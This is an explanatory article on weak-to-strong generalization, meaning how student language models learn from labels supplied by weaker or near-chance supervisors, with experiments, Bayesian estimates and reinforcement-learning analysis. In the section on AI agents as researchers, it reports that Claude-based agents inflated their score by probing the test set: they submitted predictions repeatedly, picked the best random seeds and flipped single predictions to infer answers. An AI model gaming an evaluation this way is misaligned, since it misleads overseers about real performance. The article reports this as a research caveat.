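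### Results on three kinds of task

The team used 22 language datasets, a collection of chess puzzles, and the comparisons that OpenAI had used to train ChatGPT's reward models. A reward model predicts which of two answers a person would prefer.

| Task | Chance | Gap recovered (PGR) | Effect of a larger student on PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | 50% | Over 20%, even with the smallest supervisors | Rises |
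| Chess puzzles | About 3% | Close to zero with the smallest supervisors | Falls |
| Reward modeling | 50% | Usually about 10% | Little or none |

On language tasks, the largest students often had a PGR above 50%. In chess, PGR could exceed 40% when the supervisor was not much smaller than the student. In reward modeling, PGR almost never passed 20%, even when the supervisor and student were similar in size.

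The paper plots the supervisors' accuracies but doesn't tabulate them. In an appendix, Burns and colleagues give 60% as an example of "very bad" weak labels. That is an edge of 0.10, ten times that of a 51% supervisor. If the errors were random, one label at 60% accuracy would be as informative as about 100 labels at 51%. A PGR of 20% on these tasks is therefore not evidence about supervisors barely better than chance.

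Chance accuracy is harder to define in chess. Picking at random among 30 legal moves is right about 3% of the time. A model that can't reliably write a legal move will score lower, while one that always captures the most valuable piece might score higher even though it ignores the rest of the position.

### Why some students gained almost nothing

Three explanations are possible. The labels may carry too little information, the student may copy its supervisor's mistakes, or pretraining may not have given the student a usable representation of the task.

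A rough calculation shows how much information inaccurate chess labels can carry. Suppose a supervisor finds the best of 30 legal moves 5% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over the other 29. Each label carries about 0.005 bits, so the 50,000 puzzles in each training set would carry about 270 bits. At 10% accuracy they would carry about 3,300. That isn't much for learning chess from scratch, but it could be plenty for a student that already knows the game and only has to work out what the task is. Real supervisors' errors aren't spread this evenly, because the team always took the supervisor's most likely move as the label.

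Bootstrapping offers a better test. Burns and colleagues used the smallest model's labels to train a somewhat larger model, which then labeled new puzzles for a larger one, and so on through two intermediate sizes up to the large student. Accuracy kept rising as the gap between supervisor and student grew, whereas it leveled off when the large student was trained directly on the smallest model's labels.

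This chain started with only the smallest supervisor's labels, so they must have contained more usable information than direct training extracted. This isn't a pure test of the labels, because each intermediate model added its own knowledge of chess and was trained on 50,000 new puzzles. Bootstrapping helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all in reward modeling.

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) likewise found larger gains when the supervisor and student were closer in size. A student with 7 billion parameters gained more from a supervisor of its own size than from one with 1.5 billion. But a larger supervisor presumably also gives better labels, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the size gap.

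The evidence that students copy their supervisors' errors is strongest in reward modeling. The students made a single pass through the data, so they couldn't benefit from memorizing the labels of individual comparisons. When the supervisor was much smaller than the student, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then started to fall well before the pass was over, because the student was learning the pattern in its supervisor's mistakes.

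Stopping training at the best moment, which can only be identified with correct labels, would have raised PGR by about 5 points in reward modeling and about 15 on language tasks. The student's copying of its supervisor late in training therefore explains only a small part of the 90% of the gap that was not recovered in reward modeling. Zeinalpour and Najafi point to large distillation experiments in which more labels from a weaker model eventually erased the student's advantage.

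Agreement between the student and its supervisor also shows copying. A perfect student would agree with its supervisor exactly as often as the supervisor is right. Any further agreement must come from shared mistakes, and Burns and colleagues often found noticeably more agreement than a perfect student would show on all three kinds of task.

Copying doesn't fully explain the chess results, however. Larger chess students agreed with their supervisor less than smaller ones did, yet with the smallest supervisors they were hardly better at finding the best move.

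These students already knew some chess from pretraining. Their pretraining data included games by players rated at least 1800, and larger models solved more puzzles than smaller ones even without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on labels from much weaker supervisors made some students worse at the puzzles than they had been before.

A poor representation of the task is a more plausible explanation in reward modeling. The team first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations and answers, without showing it which answers people had preferred. This raised PGR by about 10 to 20 points, and adding ideal stopping brought it to 30% to 40%. But some of the answers came from people or stronger models, so the text itself may have helped the student.

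Weak labels can also improve a student's internal features more than its answers suggest. On a subset of the language tasks, a linear classifier trained with correct labels on the student's original features was 72% accurate. After the student was fine-tuned on weak labels, the same kind of classifier reached 78%, compared with 82% for a student fine-tuned on correct labels. The classifier was also noticeably more accurate than the weakly trained student's own answers, but training it required correct labels.

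### The confidence loss

The largest improvement on language tasks came from a change to the loss function. In ordinary training, the student's target is the supervisor's label, given as a probability. Burns and colleagues replaced it with a blend:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's probability + α × student's own answer

The student's own answer is its current prediction rounded to 0 or 1. The rounding cutoff is set so that half of each batch counts as "yes", which keeps the student from giving every example the same answer. The weight α starts at zero and rises during the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

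If the supervisor gives a statement a 30% chance of being true and the student leans toward "true", ordinary training pushes the student toward 30%. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 1, or 82.5%, so training strengthens the student's disagreement.

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. Students trained with it repeated far fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, and in a few cases their answers matched the correct labels more often than the weak labels they had trained on. They also lost less performance from copying those mistakes late in training. When the supervisor was much smaller than the student, using correct labels instead of weak ones to decide when to stop added about 15 points of PGR in ordinary training but only about 5 with this loss.

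The theoretical analysis in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) also suggests that, for the standard classification loss, more confident predictions can help a student outperform its supervisor.

The confidence loss helps only if the student's own predictions are better than the supervisor's labels. It did slightly worse than ordinary training for smaller students, and on some datasets it helped little or did harm, for instance when the two models were close in size. It also specifically targets systematic errors. A loss designed to withstand random label noise brought no improvement.

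A near-chance supervisor could make the confidence loss fail badly. For the largest students, α passes one half about 13% of the way through training. From then on, the target always gives more weight to the student's current answer, even if the supervisor assigns all its probability to the opposite one. The labels therefore have to move the student toward correct answers early in training.

In a balanced two-class task, the true rule and its opposite split the data equally well, and a student can be equally confident in either. If the student has no other clue about which answer counts as "yes", it can only use the labels to choose between them. With independent errors, telling the two rules apart by two standard deviations takes about 100 labels at 60% accuracy and about 10,000 at 51%. A student that hasn't seen enough labels when α passes one half could settle on the reversed rule. It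 could also settle on an unrelated distinction, such as the topic or length of a statement, and the loss would then make it more certain. This prediction comes from the formula and hasn't been tested in the published results.

### Open models

The research group EleutherAI repeated the experiment with a supervisor of half a billion parameters, Qwen1.5 0.5B, and a student of 8 billion, Llama 3 8B. The student outperformed its supervisor on all 21 datasets where there was room to improve. Four other datasets were so easy that every model scored almost perfectly.

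The confidence loss beat ordinary training on 16 of those 21 datasets, but the average difference was too small to rule out chance (p = 0.135). This is consistent with the earlier result, since the loss also had little effect on models of roughly this size in the original experiments.

EleutherAI also had the trained student relabel its own training data, then trained a fresh copy on the new labels. Two rounds of this did not consistently improve results. The group warned that after many rounds, the student might converge on whatever distinction is easiest for it to make, whether or not it relates to the task. EleutherAI also tried dropping or relabeling examples where a simple classifier using the student's features disagreed with the supervisor. This usually did worse than plain training.

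Very small models can show almost no gain. In one run of the code that OpenAI released, the GPT-2 supervisor was 65.0% accurate, and the GPT-2 Medium student trained on its labels reached 65.5%. GPT-2 Medium reached 69.9% with correct labels, so PGR was about 10%, but a half-point gain in a single run could easily be noise. When a fine-tuned copy of GPT-2 Medium supplied the labels instead, the student scored 68.9%, so in both cases its accuracy ended up close to its supervisor's.

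### AI agents as researchers

In April 2026, Wen and colleagues reported a much higher PGR, using methods that AI agents had developed. The student was Qwen3-4B-Base and the supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat. The supervisor beat random guessing by design, so the study did not test supervisors at chance.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days. They worked for a total of 800 hours, which cost about $18,000. Giving each agent a different research direction led to faster progress and a better final result than letting them choose freely.

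One method, with a PGR of 0.93, first searched the student's features, without using labels, for a direction whose two ends behaved like "better" and "worse". It then used the supervisor's labels to decide which end was "better", and gave more weight to examples where the direction and the labels agreed. Another method, with a PGR of 0.78, estimated how likely each weak label was to be correct.

The figure of 0.97 probably overstates how well the best method would do on new data. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, which in effect turned the test set into a validation set. Some agents trained with many random seeds and kept the model that scored highest. Others changed one prediction at a time and used the change in score to infer the correct answer.

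Trials on other tasks are more informative. Wen and colleagues applied two of the methods to math and computer code, adjusting only their settings. The best method worked on both. The other, which relied on the student's unaided answers, worked on math but failed on code, where those answers were much weaker.

The team also tried the label-correcting method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The 0.5-point gain was within the noise. The base model's own preferences between answers were too weak to correct the labels. The researchers suspect that they elicited those preferences poorly, since they only asked the model to choose A or B without reasoning first.

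### Keeping only the labels most likely to be right

A supervisor that is usually wrong can still be useful if someone can tell when it is right. Burns and colleagues tried keeping only the 5% to 20% of labels in which the supervisor was most confident. This filtering helped when the labels were about 60% accurate and stopped helping once accuracy reached around 70% to 80%.

Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, train a small network that uses the supervisor's internal state after answering to estimate the probability that the answer is correct. The student then trains only on the answers with the highest estimates.

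The weakest chess supervisor, Qwen3-0.6B, solved 6.9% of the test puzzles. The table shows the students' accuracy after training on 50,000 puzzles and the PGR calculated from the same scores.

| Student | Unfiltered weak labels | PGR, unfiltered | Filtered weak labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 22.1% | 94% | 25.4% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.0% | 68% | 35.4% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.7% | 89% | 38.0% | 37.0% |
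| Qwen3-14B | 38.1% | 95% | 44.1% | 39.9% |

Even without the filter, students of a supervisor that was usually wrong came fairly close to students trained on correct labels. The chess curves from 2023, by contrast, were flat, but the two experiments began with very different students. The students here scored 0% before training, often because they didn't write a valid move at all, so even a wrong label showed them what an answer should look like. The 2023 students had already seen the notation in pretraining, so the labels could help them less and hurt them more.

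The labels may also have been more than 6.9% accurate. If they were only 6.9% accurate, always predicting a 6.9% chance that a label was correct would give a mean squared error of 0.064. The filter's error was higher, at 0.113, even though its probabilities were well calibrated, so probably at least 10% of the labels were correct on the puzzles used to test it.

About 95% of the labels that the filter kept were correct. The filter offers the same advantage as a labeler who can say "I don't know", but it had to be trained on puzzles with known solutions to identify which answers to trust. Its AUC was 0.76 with 100 of these puzzles and 0.96 with 50,000. A filter trained on chess was almost useless on multiple-choice questions, with an AUC of 0.56.

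Filtering also made bootstrapping more effective. Qwen3-14B reached 48.2% with a chain of filtered students, compared with 44.1% in a single step. Without the filter, the chain gained only one point.

PGR would have been misleading on multiple-choice questions. One supervisor averaged 43.1%, while a much larger student, OLMo2-13B, already scored 73.8% before training and reached 81.2% with correct labels. The untrained student would have had a PGR of 81%. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore measured each gain from the student's untrained score. By this measure, training on unfiltered labels recovered 12% of the possible improvement, and training on filtered labels recovered 96%.

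Their math experiments include a supervisor that solved only 4.3% of problems from AIME, a competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. That is still about 40 times the rate expected from random guessing. The supervisor labeled a different set of problems, and training Qwen3-8B on those unfiltered labels raised its AIME score from 18.9% to 26.0%. Training on correct labels raised it to 27.4%.

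Qwen models can improve at math even when the rewards are uninformative, so the team repeated the test with Llama 3.1 8B. Its supervisor, Gemma 3 1B, scored 43.5% on a set of competition problems. Unfiltered labels lowered the student's score from 45.8% to 43.0%, while filtered ones raised it to 51.1%, close to the 51.7% it reached with correct labels.

### Experiments that vary the accuracy of the labels

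No published study appears to have lowered a real language-model supervisor's accuracy step by step to chance while keeping the student, the task and the number of labels fixed. Using smaller and smaller supervisors doesn't isolate the effect of accuracy, because it changes the kind of errors as well as their number.

Artificial errors are easier to control. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) trained a model with about 395 million parameters to choose among named options, such as which department should handle a customer's message. Trained on all 2,818 examples with their original labels, the model was 86.9% accurate. Replacing 20% of the labels with random wrong ones lowered accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, and replacing 40% lowered it by 8.7.

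When 20% of the labels were wrong and each wrong label named the option most easily confused with the right one, performance fell by 7.4 points, more than twice as much as with random errors. Each figure comes from a single run. Even at the highest noise level, about 60% of the labels were correct, so none of the label sets was close to chance accuracy.

*REALM* (Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues, 2026) used poorer labels. In one setting, three simulated annotators were right 90%, 10% and 10% of the time, and each labeled a different third of the questions. On four-choice questions, about 37% of the labels were correct, compared with 25% by chance. With errors spread evenly across the wrong options, each wrong option came up about 21% of the time, 16 points less often than the right answer.

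One method estimates each annotator's reliability while it trains the student. It beat ordinary training in 152 of 162 simulated settings, by 5 points on average. But the labels came from one good annotator and two bad ones, and the method was given the source of each label. That information would not help with a single supervisor that was right 37% of the time, because every label would have the same source.

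## When the student's prior knowledge does the work of the labels

With a near-chance supervisor, a large pretrained student's prior can outweigh thousands of labels. Under Bayes' rule, each label multiplies the odds between two candidate rules by the ratio of the label's probabilities under them. In logarithms, the contributions of the prior and the labels add, so they can be compared directly.

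Suppose two rules give different answers on a share D of inputs, one of them is true, and the supervisor's errors are random. Where the rules differ, the true one predicts the supervisor's label with probability 1/2 + γ and the false one with probability 1/2 − γ. On average, each label therefore raises the log-odds of the true rule by

D × 2γ × ln((1/2 + γ)/(1/2 − γ)) ≈ 8Dγ²

in nats, the natural-logarithm version of bits (one nat is about 1.44 bits). For a 51% supervisor and a choice between a rule and its exact opposite, where D = 1, that is 0.0008 nats. Going from even odds to 99 to 1 takes ln 99, or 4.6 nats, which is about 5,700 labels.

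This is only an average. After 5,700 labels the log-odds have a standard deviation of 3.0 nats, and the false rule is still ahead about one time in 15. The true rule is 99% likely to be ahead after about 13,500 labels.

### The rule "copy the supervisor"

In EleutherAI's interpretation of its own experiments, the labels are stronger evidence for the weak model's rules of thumb than for the truth, but the student starts with a higher prior on the truth.

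How long the prior keeps favoring the truth depends on the supervisor. Suppose the supervisor is a fixed model that always gives its most likely answer, and the student's possible rules include "copy the supervisor". Copying predicts every label with certainty, while "truth plus random noise" predicts a 51%-accurate supervisor's labels hardly better than a coin flip, so each label favors copying by H(η) bits, which is 0.9997 here. If the prior makes copying 2^K times less likely than the truth, about K labels are enough to cancel that difference.

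The table compares the two speeds. The middle column assumes that the true rule starts out ten times less likely than an unrelated rule, which agrees with it half the time.

| Supervisor's accuracy | Labels for the truth to make up a tenfold disadvantage | Labels for copying to make up 10,000 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 8 | 12,300 |
| 60% | 57 | 10,300 |
| 51% | 5,800 | 10,000 |
| 50.1% | 580,000 | 10,000 |

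When the supervisor is 51% accurate, there is still a range in which the student has found the correct answers and has not yet started copying the supervisor. At 50.1% that range is gone, because the student starts copying long before it would find the correct answers.

The size of K depends on how easily the student can describe the supervisor's rule. Writing out the weights of a half-billion-parameter model would take billions of bits, but "true if longer than twelve words" might take a couple of dozen. If the errors are random, the student can copy them only by listing them, and the list takes as many bits as it saves.

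Copying also gains much less if the supervisor samples its answers. Suppose the supervisor is right 56% of the time on half of the statements and 46% of the time on the other half, for an average of 51%. Knowing which probability applies to each statement improves the prediction of its label by only about 0.007 bits, so copying needs about 140 labels to make up each bit of its handicap.

### Demski's analysis

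In an Alignment Forum post also called *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Abram Demski (2025) asked why a strong Bayesian student wouldn't just copy its weak supervisor, since a larger model should contain everything the smaller one does. Demski answered that the student may contain each of the weak model's hypotheses but not the particular mixture of them that produced the labels.

In Demski's example, a weak model gives equal weight to "always heads" and "always tails". Sampling one flip at a time produces a sequence like heads, tails, tails, heads. A student that knows both hypotheses may not have a third one for a fair coin. Demski compares this to emulating an old game console, which takes a machine much more powerful than the console.

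A reader objected that the weak model in this example never behaves like a fair coin, because it is committed to either all heads or all tails. Demski conceded that the example was confusing and offered another. Suppose 90% of the weak model's samples are aligned (they do what its developers want) and 10% are not. To copy the weak model, a student would need a hypothesis that predicts this mix. A student that has only the "aligned" and "misaligned" hypotheses will settle on "aligned", because it fits the samples better. Demski added that this account probably understates the role of gradient descent.

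The example has to allow for noise, because a strict Bayesian would rule out both hypotheses after seeing one sample of each kind. But then, as Demski notes without offering a solution, a student that can't explain a textbook's typos might treat them as random noise and reproduce them at the same rate. A classifier can avoid this by always giving the more likely answer. If it has learned "the truth with 49% noise", it will then always be right, whereas it would be right only 51% of the time if it sampled its answers.

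Demski still expects a strong enough student to end up copying the weak model, and sooner if its pretraining data include that model's output. As a remedy, Demski proposes virtual evidence, where each label shifts the odds by a limited factor instead of being treated as a fact. Endless small shifts would still lead to copying, so Demski also caps their total, which makes later labels count for less and less.

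Near chance, such a cap also limits how far the labels can correct the student's prior. Suppose each label counts as a fraction of an ordinary one, and the fractions add up to 5,700. Copying can then never gain more than 5,700 bits, but the expected evidence for the true rule against its opposite also stops at 99 to 1, so the labels can't correct a prior that is wrong by much more than that. The cap does make the evidence steadier. If 570,000 labels count for a hundredth each, the standard deviation of the log-odds is 0.3 nats, compared with 3.0 for 5,700 labels at full weight. Demski left the size of an update undefined and didn't expect the idea to help with superhuman performance.

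### Testing whether the labels contributed anything

An accurate student may owe nothing to its supervisor. Experimenters can check this with extra runs that change only the labels:

- Give the student no labels, only a description of the task.
- Shuffle the labels among the inputs, which keeps the format and the frequency of each label but destroys their connection to the truth.
- Flip every label. If the labels decide the result in a two-class task, accuracy should drop as far below 50% as it was above.

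A result in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, by Krishna Kumar (2025), shows why the first comparison isn't enough. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model judging whether two questions were duplicates scored 40.6% with no examples and 78.4% with eight correctly labeled examples in its prompt. It still scored 71.6% when all eight labels were reversed, so about four fifths of the gain didn't depend on the labels being correct.

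The average score after training on shuffled labels can be misleading. Suppose a student has already sorted statements into true and false but hasn't identified which group is true. Trained on shuffled labels, it will score near 100% in some runs and near 0% in others. The average of 50% would suggest that the student had learned everything from the real labels. The spread between runs shows that the student had already sorted the statements, and that the real labels supplied only the one bit identifying the true group.

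### Random and reversed labels in a prompt

Many of these controls come from research on in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested six models with up to 175 billion parameters, usually with 16 examples. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered performance by only 0 to 5 points. In three of four settings, examples whose labels were all wrong kept at least 92% of the improvement that correctly labeled examples gave over no examples.

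The examples seemed to help mainly by showing what the texts and the possible answers looked like. Taking the texts from an unrelated source usually lowered scores by 3 to 16 points. Using random English words as labels lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label from the text.

Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) found in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* that some large models do follow the labels. When they reversed every label in the prompt, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Smaller models often stayed at or above chance, as did models with instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that training models on examples labeled with arbitrary symbols can restore their ability to follow reversed labels.

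Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, disputed both conclusions. They measured the probability that models gave to the right answer, which can change even when accuracy doesn't, and used as many examples as would fit in the prompt. In this setup, random labels almost always hurt models that could do the task with correct ones. The harm grew with the number of examples, and the largest model they tested got worse on all nine tasks. Given private messages from two of the researchers, the models also learned to identify who wrote each one, a task that can't have been in the pretraining data.

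Kossen and colleagues found that even fairly small models could follow reversed labels better than chance. But the models' confidence leveled off lower than with normal labels, and more examples didn't close the gap. They also gave more weight to examples near the end of the prompt.

That is not how an ideal Bayesian would behave. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (2024) models the process as updating a prior over tasks, in which all the probability eventually moves to the task that best predicts the examples. A learner that expects 10% of labels to be wrong should multiply the odds of the reversed rule by 9 for each reversed example. After eight, that is 43 million to one. Yet in Krishna Kumar's tests, eight reversed examples took the Llama model's accuracy on film reviews from over 90% to about 48%. It had stopped giving the right answers without adopting the reversed rule.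 (Krishna Kumar also reports an "override rate" of exactly zero, but that is true by definition, since it counts answers that match both the correct label and its opposite.)

These results vary with the task and the model. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that all the models it tested, including some without the usual transformer design, could learn reversed labels on tasks that depend on understanding a given text.

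A prompt full of identical labels does far more harm than one with random labels. In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) had six models with up to 8 billion parameters classify descriptions as "dog" or "cat". When all eight examples were labeled "cat", accuracy on dogs fell to between 0% and 12%, compared with 51% to 86% for a balanced prompt. With nonsense words as labels, the models gave the correct word a probability below 0.2%. In one model, the middle layers still represented the right answer, but later layers overrode it. So a supervisor that always answers "cat" could be much worse for a student than one that answers at random, although both are right half the time on balanced data.

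### Elicitation without labels

If the student already encodes the answers, a researcher can try to extract them without labels. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, looks for a direction in a model's internal features that gives a statement and its negation opposite scores, because exactly one of the two is true.

Logic alone doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) followed the original practice of scoring both ends and reporting the better one, which itself requires some correct labels. They also cite an objection by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues that many other prominent features satisfy the same logic. For example, negating a sentence often reverses whether its tone is positive or negative.

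Their own method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels that the pretrained model finds mutually predictable. The score for a set of labels is

α × (sum of the log-probability of each label given all the others) − (number of contradictions)

where α sets the balance between the two parts. The search works as follows:

1. Label a few examples at random, typically eight.
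2. Pick an example and give it the label that the model considers most likely, given all the current labels.
3. Resolve contradictions, such as two different answers to one math problem both marked correct.
4. Keep the change if the score rises. If the score falls, keep it only with a probability that shrinks as the search goes on.

Without the check for contradictions, the search can end up giving every example the same label, because identical labels are perfectly predictable. On one task this happened almost every time.

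| Task | CCS, best layer and direction | ICM | Training on provided labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are these math solutions correct? | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Are these claims true? | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Which answer is more helpful and harmless? | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |
| Which blog post did a man write? | – | 79.7% | 80.5% |

The provided labels were correct except in the third row, where they came from one human annotator per example. CCS's 53% in that row could be luck, since it is the best result across many layers and two directions.

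On the first three tasks, simply prompting the pretrained model often did no better than guessing. A no-label control based on one prompt can therefore badly underestimate the student's prior knowledge. A method like ICM is a stronger control.

In the blog task, five recruited people labeled 48 training examples with 53.8% accuracy, which is close to chance. If their errors were independent, 48 such labels would favor the right rule over its opposite by only about 1.7 to 1 on average. Prompting the model with these labels brought out much less of its ability than ICM did.

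ICM's labels also worked better in prompts than equally accurate labels with random errors. Wen, Ankner and colleagues suspect that this is because ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task. That advantage should shrink with more data, which averages out random errors but not the student's own misconceptions.

In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) attribute such results to supervision from the pretrained prior. They subtract a penalty from a rule's accuracy on N correct labels. The penalty is roughly √(b/N) for a rule that takes b bits to describe under the prior, so the number of labels needed grows in proportion to b. They prove that the prior closest to the process that generates the data gives the best worst-case guarantee, and argue that a pretrained model is the closest one available. The guarantee is about a lower bound,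 and they didn't directly compare the method with other ways of penalizing complicated rules.

Prior knowledge can't replace labels when the labels follow a preference the student hasn't learned. Wen, Ankner and colleagues built a set of poem pairs in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. They asked the model only which poem was better, so it couldn't infer this rule, and ICM did no better than guessing.

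Even when the student already has the right concept, something must pick it out. In ICM, the wording of the task does this, because "true" and "helpful" already mean something to the model. This is presumably why ICM did only moderately worse when all of its starting labels were wrong. Without such a description, labels are needed to identify the concept. Choosing among 100 concepts, each with two possible signs, takes about 7.6 bits of information. Eight correct labels might be enough, but a supervisor that is right 51% of the time would have to provide at least 26,000.

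Choosing only the sign takes fewer labels, but still many. Suppose the student's direction separates true from false with 90% accuracy, and the supervisor's errors are independent of the student's. The direction's predictions will match a 51% accurate supervisor's labels on 50.8% of examples, and it takes about 15,600 labels for that rate to be two standard deviations from chance. The AI agents' method that used CCS chose the sign using the weak labels.

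### A posterior that falls back on the prior

The label-correcting method that Wen and colleagues' AI agents developed, called EM Posterior, applies Bayes' rule to each training example:

1. Ask the untrained student which of two answers is better, using several wordings and both orders. The average strength of its preference gives a prior for the example.
2. Estimate how often the supervisor answers "A" when A is better, and how often it does so when B is better. Both rates can vary with the supervisor's confidence, the student's preference and how stable that preference is.
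3. Combine the prior with these rates to get the probability that A is better.
4. Train the student on these probabilities, use its new predictions to re-estimate the supervisor's reliability, and repeat once more.

Suppose the student gives A a 70% chance of being better, and the supervisor answers "B". If the supervisor answers "A" 80% of the time when A is better and 30% of the time when B is, the odds for A become

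(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.7) = 2/3

and the probability drops to 40%. The label has changed the student's mind. If the two rates are instead 51% and 49%, the probability only drops to 69%. An answer of "A" would have raised it to 71%.

With a near-chance supervisor, the method trains the student on its own predictions. That is sensible if those predictions are good, though a high PGR may then reflect only the student's prior knowledge. If they are poor, the method has no other useful training signal, which fits its failure on code and in the trial with Claude Sonnet 4.

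The reliability estimates have a similar weakness. The method has no correct labels, so it estimates the supervisor's reliability partly from the student's own predictions. When the student is confidently wrong and the supervisor is right, the method can rate the supervisor as unreliable.

### Many poor labels or a few good ones

If labels mostly point the student to a concept it already has, a few reliable labels may be a better use of a budget than many poor ones. Mallen and Belrose (2024) measured this trade-off in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*. They set hypothetical prices of $1 for a correct label and 10 cents for a weak one. A half-billion-parameter model supplied the weak labels. The student, Llama 3 8B, trained first on the weak labels and then on the correct ones. The table shows the best split for each budget, averaged over three two-class tasks.

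| Budget | Student's accuracy | Share of labels that were weak |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

A very small budget bought too few correct labels to train on, while weak labels at least moved the student in the right direction. With a large budget, weak labels were a waste. For budgets in between, training on many weak labels first and then on some correct ones worked best. At $257, using the correct labels on the examples the student was least sure about after its weak training raised accuracy from 77% to 79%, though the difference is about the size of the error bars.

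Putting two weakly labeled examples in every prompt during training added as much as 5 points. Whether those examples were labeled correctly made little difference, as Min and colleagues would have predicted, but the quality of the fine-tuning labels mattered a lot.

More capable students needed fewer labels. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, 1,024 correct labels didn't reliably bring out Llama 3 8B's knowledge, while 256 brought out most of the 70-billion-parameter version's knowledge. GPT-4o mini reached 92% with about ten labels, the fewest that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepts. Mallen and Belrose caution that GPT-4o mini's earlier training may have made the test especially easy.

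None of their experiments used a supervisor close to chance, where weak labels would be a much worse bargain. If errors are random, a label at a tenth of the price is worth buying only if the supervisor is at least 66% accurate. When a student is choosing between a concept and its opposite, one label that is 99% reliable moves even odds to 99 to 1. The same shift would take about 5,700 labels from a 51% accurate supervisor, which would cost $570 at 10 cents each.

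## Reinforcement learning from graders barely better than random

In reinforcement learning, the student writes its own answers and the supervisor only grades them. For each question, the student samples a group of answers, often eight or sixteen. The grader marks each one right (1) or wrong (0), and training makes answers with above-average grades more likely and the others less likely. The most common algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), gives each answer a push called its advantage:

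advantage = (its grade − the group's average grade) / (standard deviation of the group's grades)

If every answer in a group gets the same grade, all the advantages are zero and the student learns nothing from that group.

Developers use this method on math and code, where a program can compare an answer with a key or run software tests. They call it reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, but the graders still make mistakes. Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and found that programs that compare answers with a key mostly err by rejecting correct answers in an unexpected format, while language models used as graders mostly err by accepting wrong ones.

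### J, the counterpart of the edge

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers that the grader accepts, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The difference between them is

J = TPR − FPR

J is 1 for a perfect grader, 0 for one whose grades are unrelated to correctness, and negative for one that accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones. If half of the student's answers are right, the grader's accuracy is 1/2 + J/2, so J is twice the edge γ.

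A grader can be accurate but useless when most answers are wrong, as in the earlier example where most transactions were honest. Suppose a student gives 1,000 answers to hard questions and only 50 are correct. The grader accepts 3 of the 50 correct answers and 53 of the 950 wrong ones. It grades 3 + 897 = 900 answers correctly, so it is 90% accurate. But it accepts 6.0% of correct answers and 5.6% of wrong ones, so J is only 0.004. If the student improved until 95% of its answers were correct, the same grader's accuracy would fall to about 10%, while J would stay the same.

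### Why a small positive J should only slow learning

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how J affects GRPO. Let p be the probability that the student answers a given question wrongly. A correct answer earns an average grade of TPR and a wrong one earns FPR, so the gap between them is J. Dividing by the standard deviation σ of the grades makes the gap in advantage J/σ. In the simplest case, with one kind of right answer and one kind of wrong answer, p changes at the rate

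dp/dt = −c × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

where c depends on the learning rate. One factor of p(1 − p) is there because the student needs both right and wrong answers to compare. The other is there because a given push moves a probability less when it is already near 0 or 1.

Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction. If J is positive, wrong answers die out, and the size of J affects only how fast, which Rad and colleagues summarize as "rate, not fate". If J is zero, the student only drifts at random, and if J is negative, wrong answers take over. When half the answers are wrong and the grader's two error rates are equal, σ is 0.5 regardless of J, so learning speed is proportional to J. A grader with J = 0.02, equivalent to a 51% supervisor, would need 50 times as many steps as a perfect one.

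That figure is optimistic because the equation describes only the average update and ignores randomness. The random part of each update doesn't shrink with J, so by the 1/γ² law, the number of graded answers needed to distinguish the signal from the noise grows like 1/J², a 2,500-fold increase here. The last few errors also disappear more slowly if the grader sometimes rejects correct answers. The error rate then eventually falls like 1/t, where t is training time, instead of like 1/t² as it does with a perfect grader.

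The student must also sometimes produce a correct answer, because training can't reinforce an answer that never appears. Many developers add a KL penalty, which pulls the student back toward its starting point. Rad and colleagues show that training then ends where this pull balances the push from the reward. A smaller J moves that point closer to the untrained student, so with a penalty, noise affects the final accuracy as well as the speed of training.

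### The coding experiment

The team tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems, with eight answers per problem and no KL penalty. They graded each answer with software tests, then flipped grades at random to produce the chosen error rates. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 steps. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 held-out problems on the first try.

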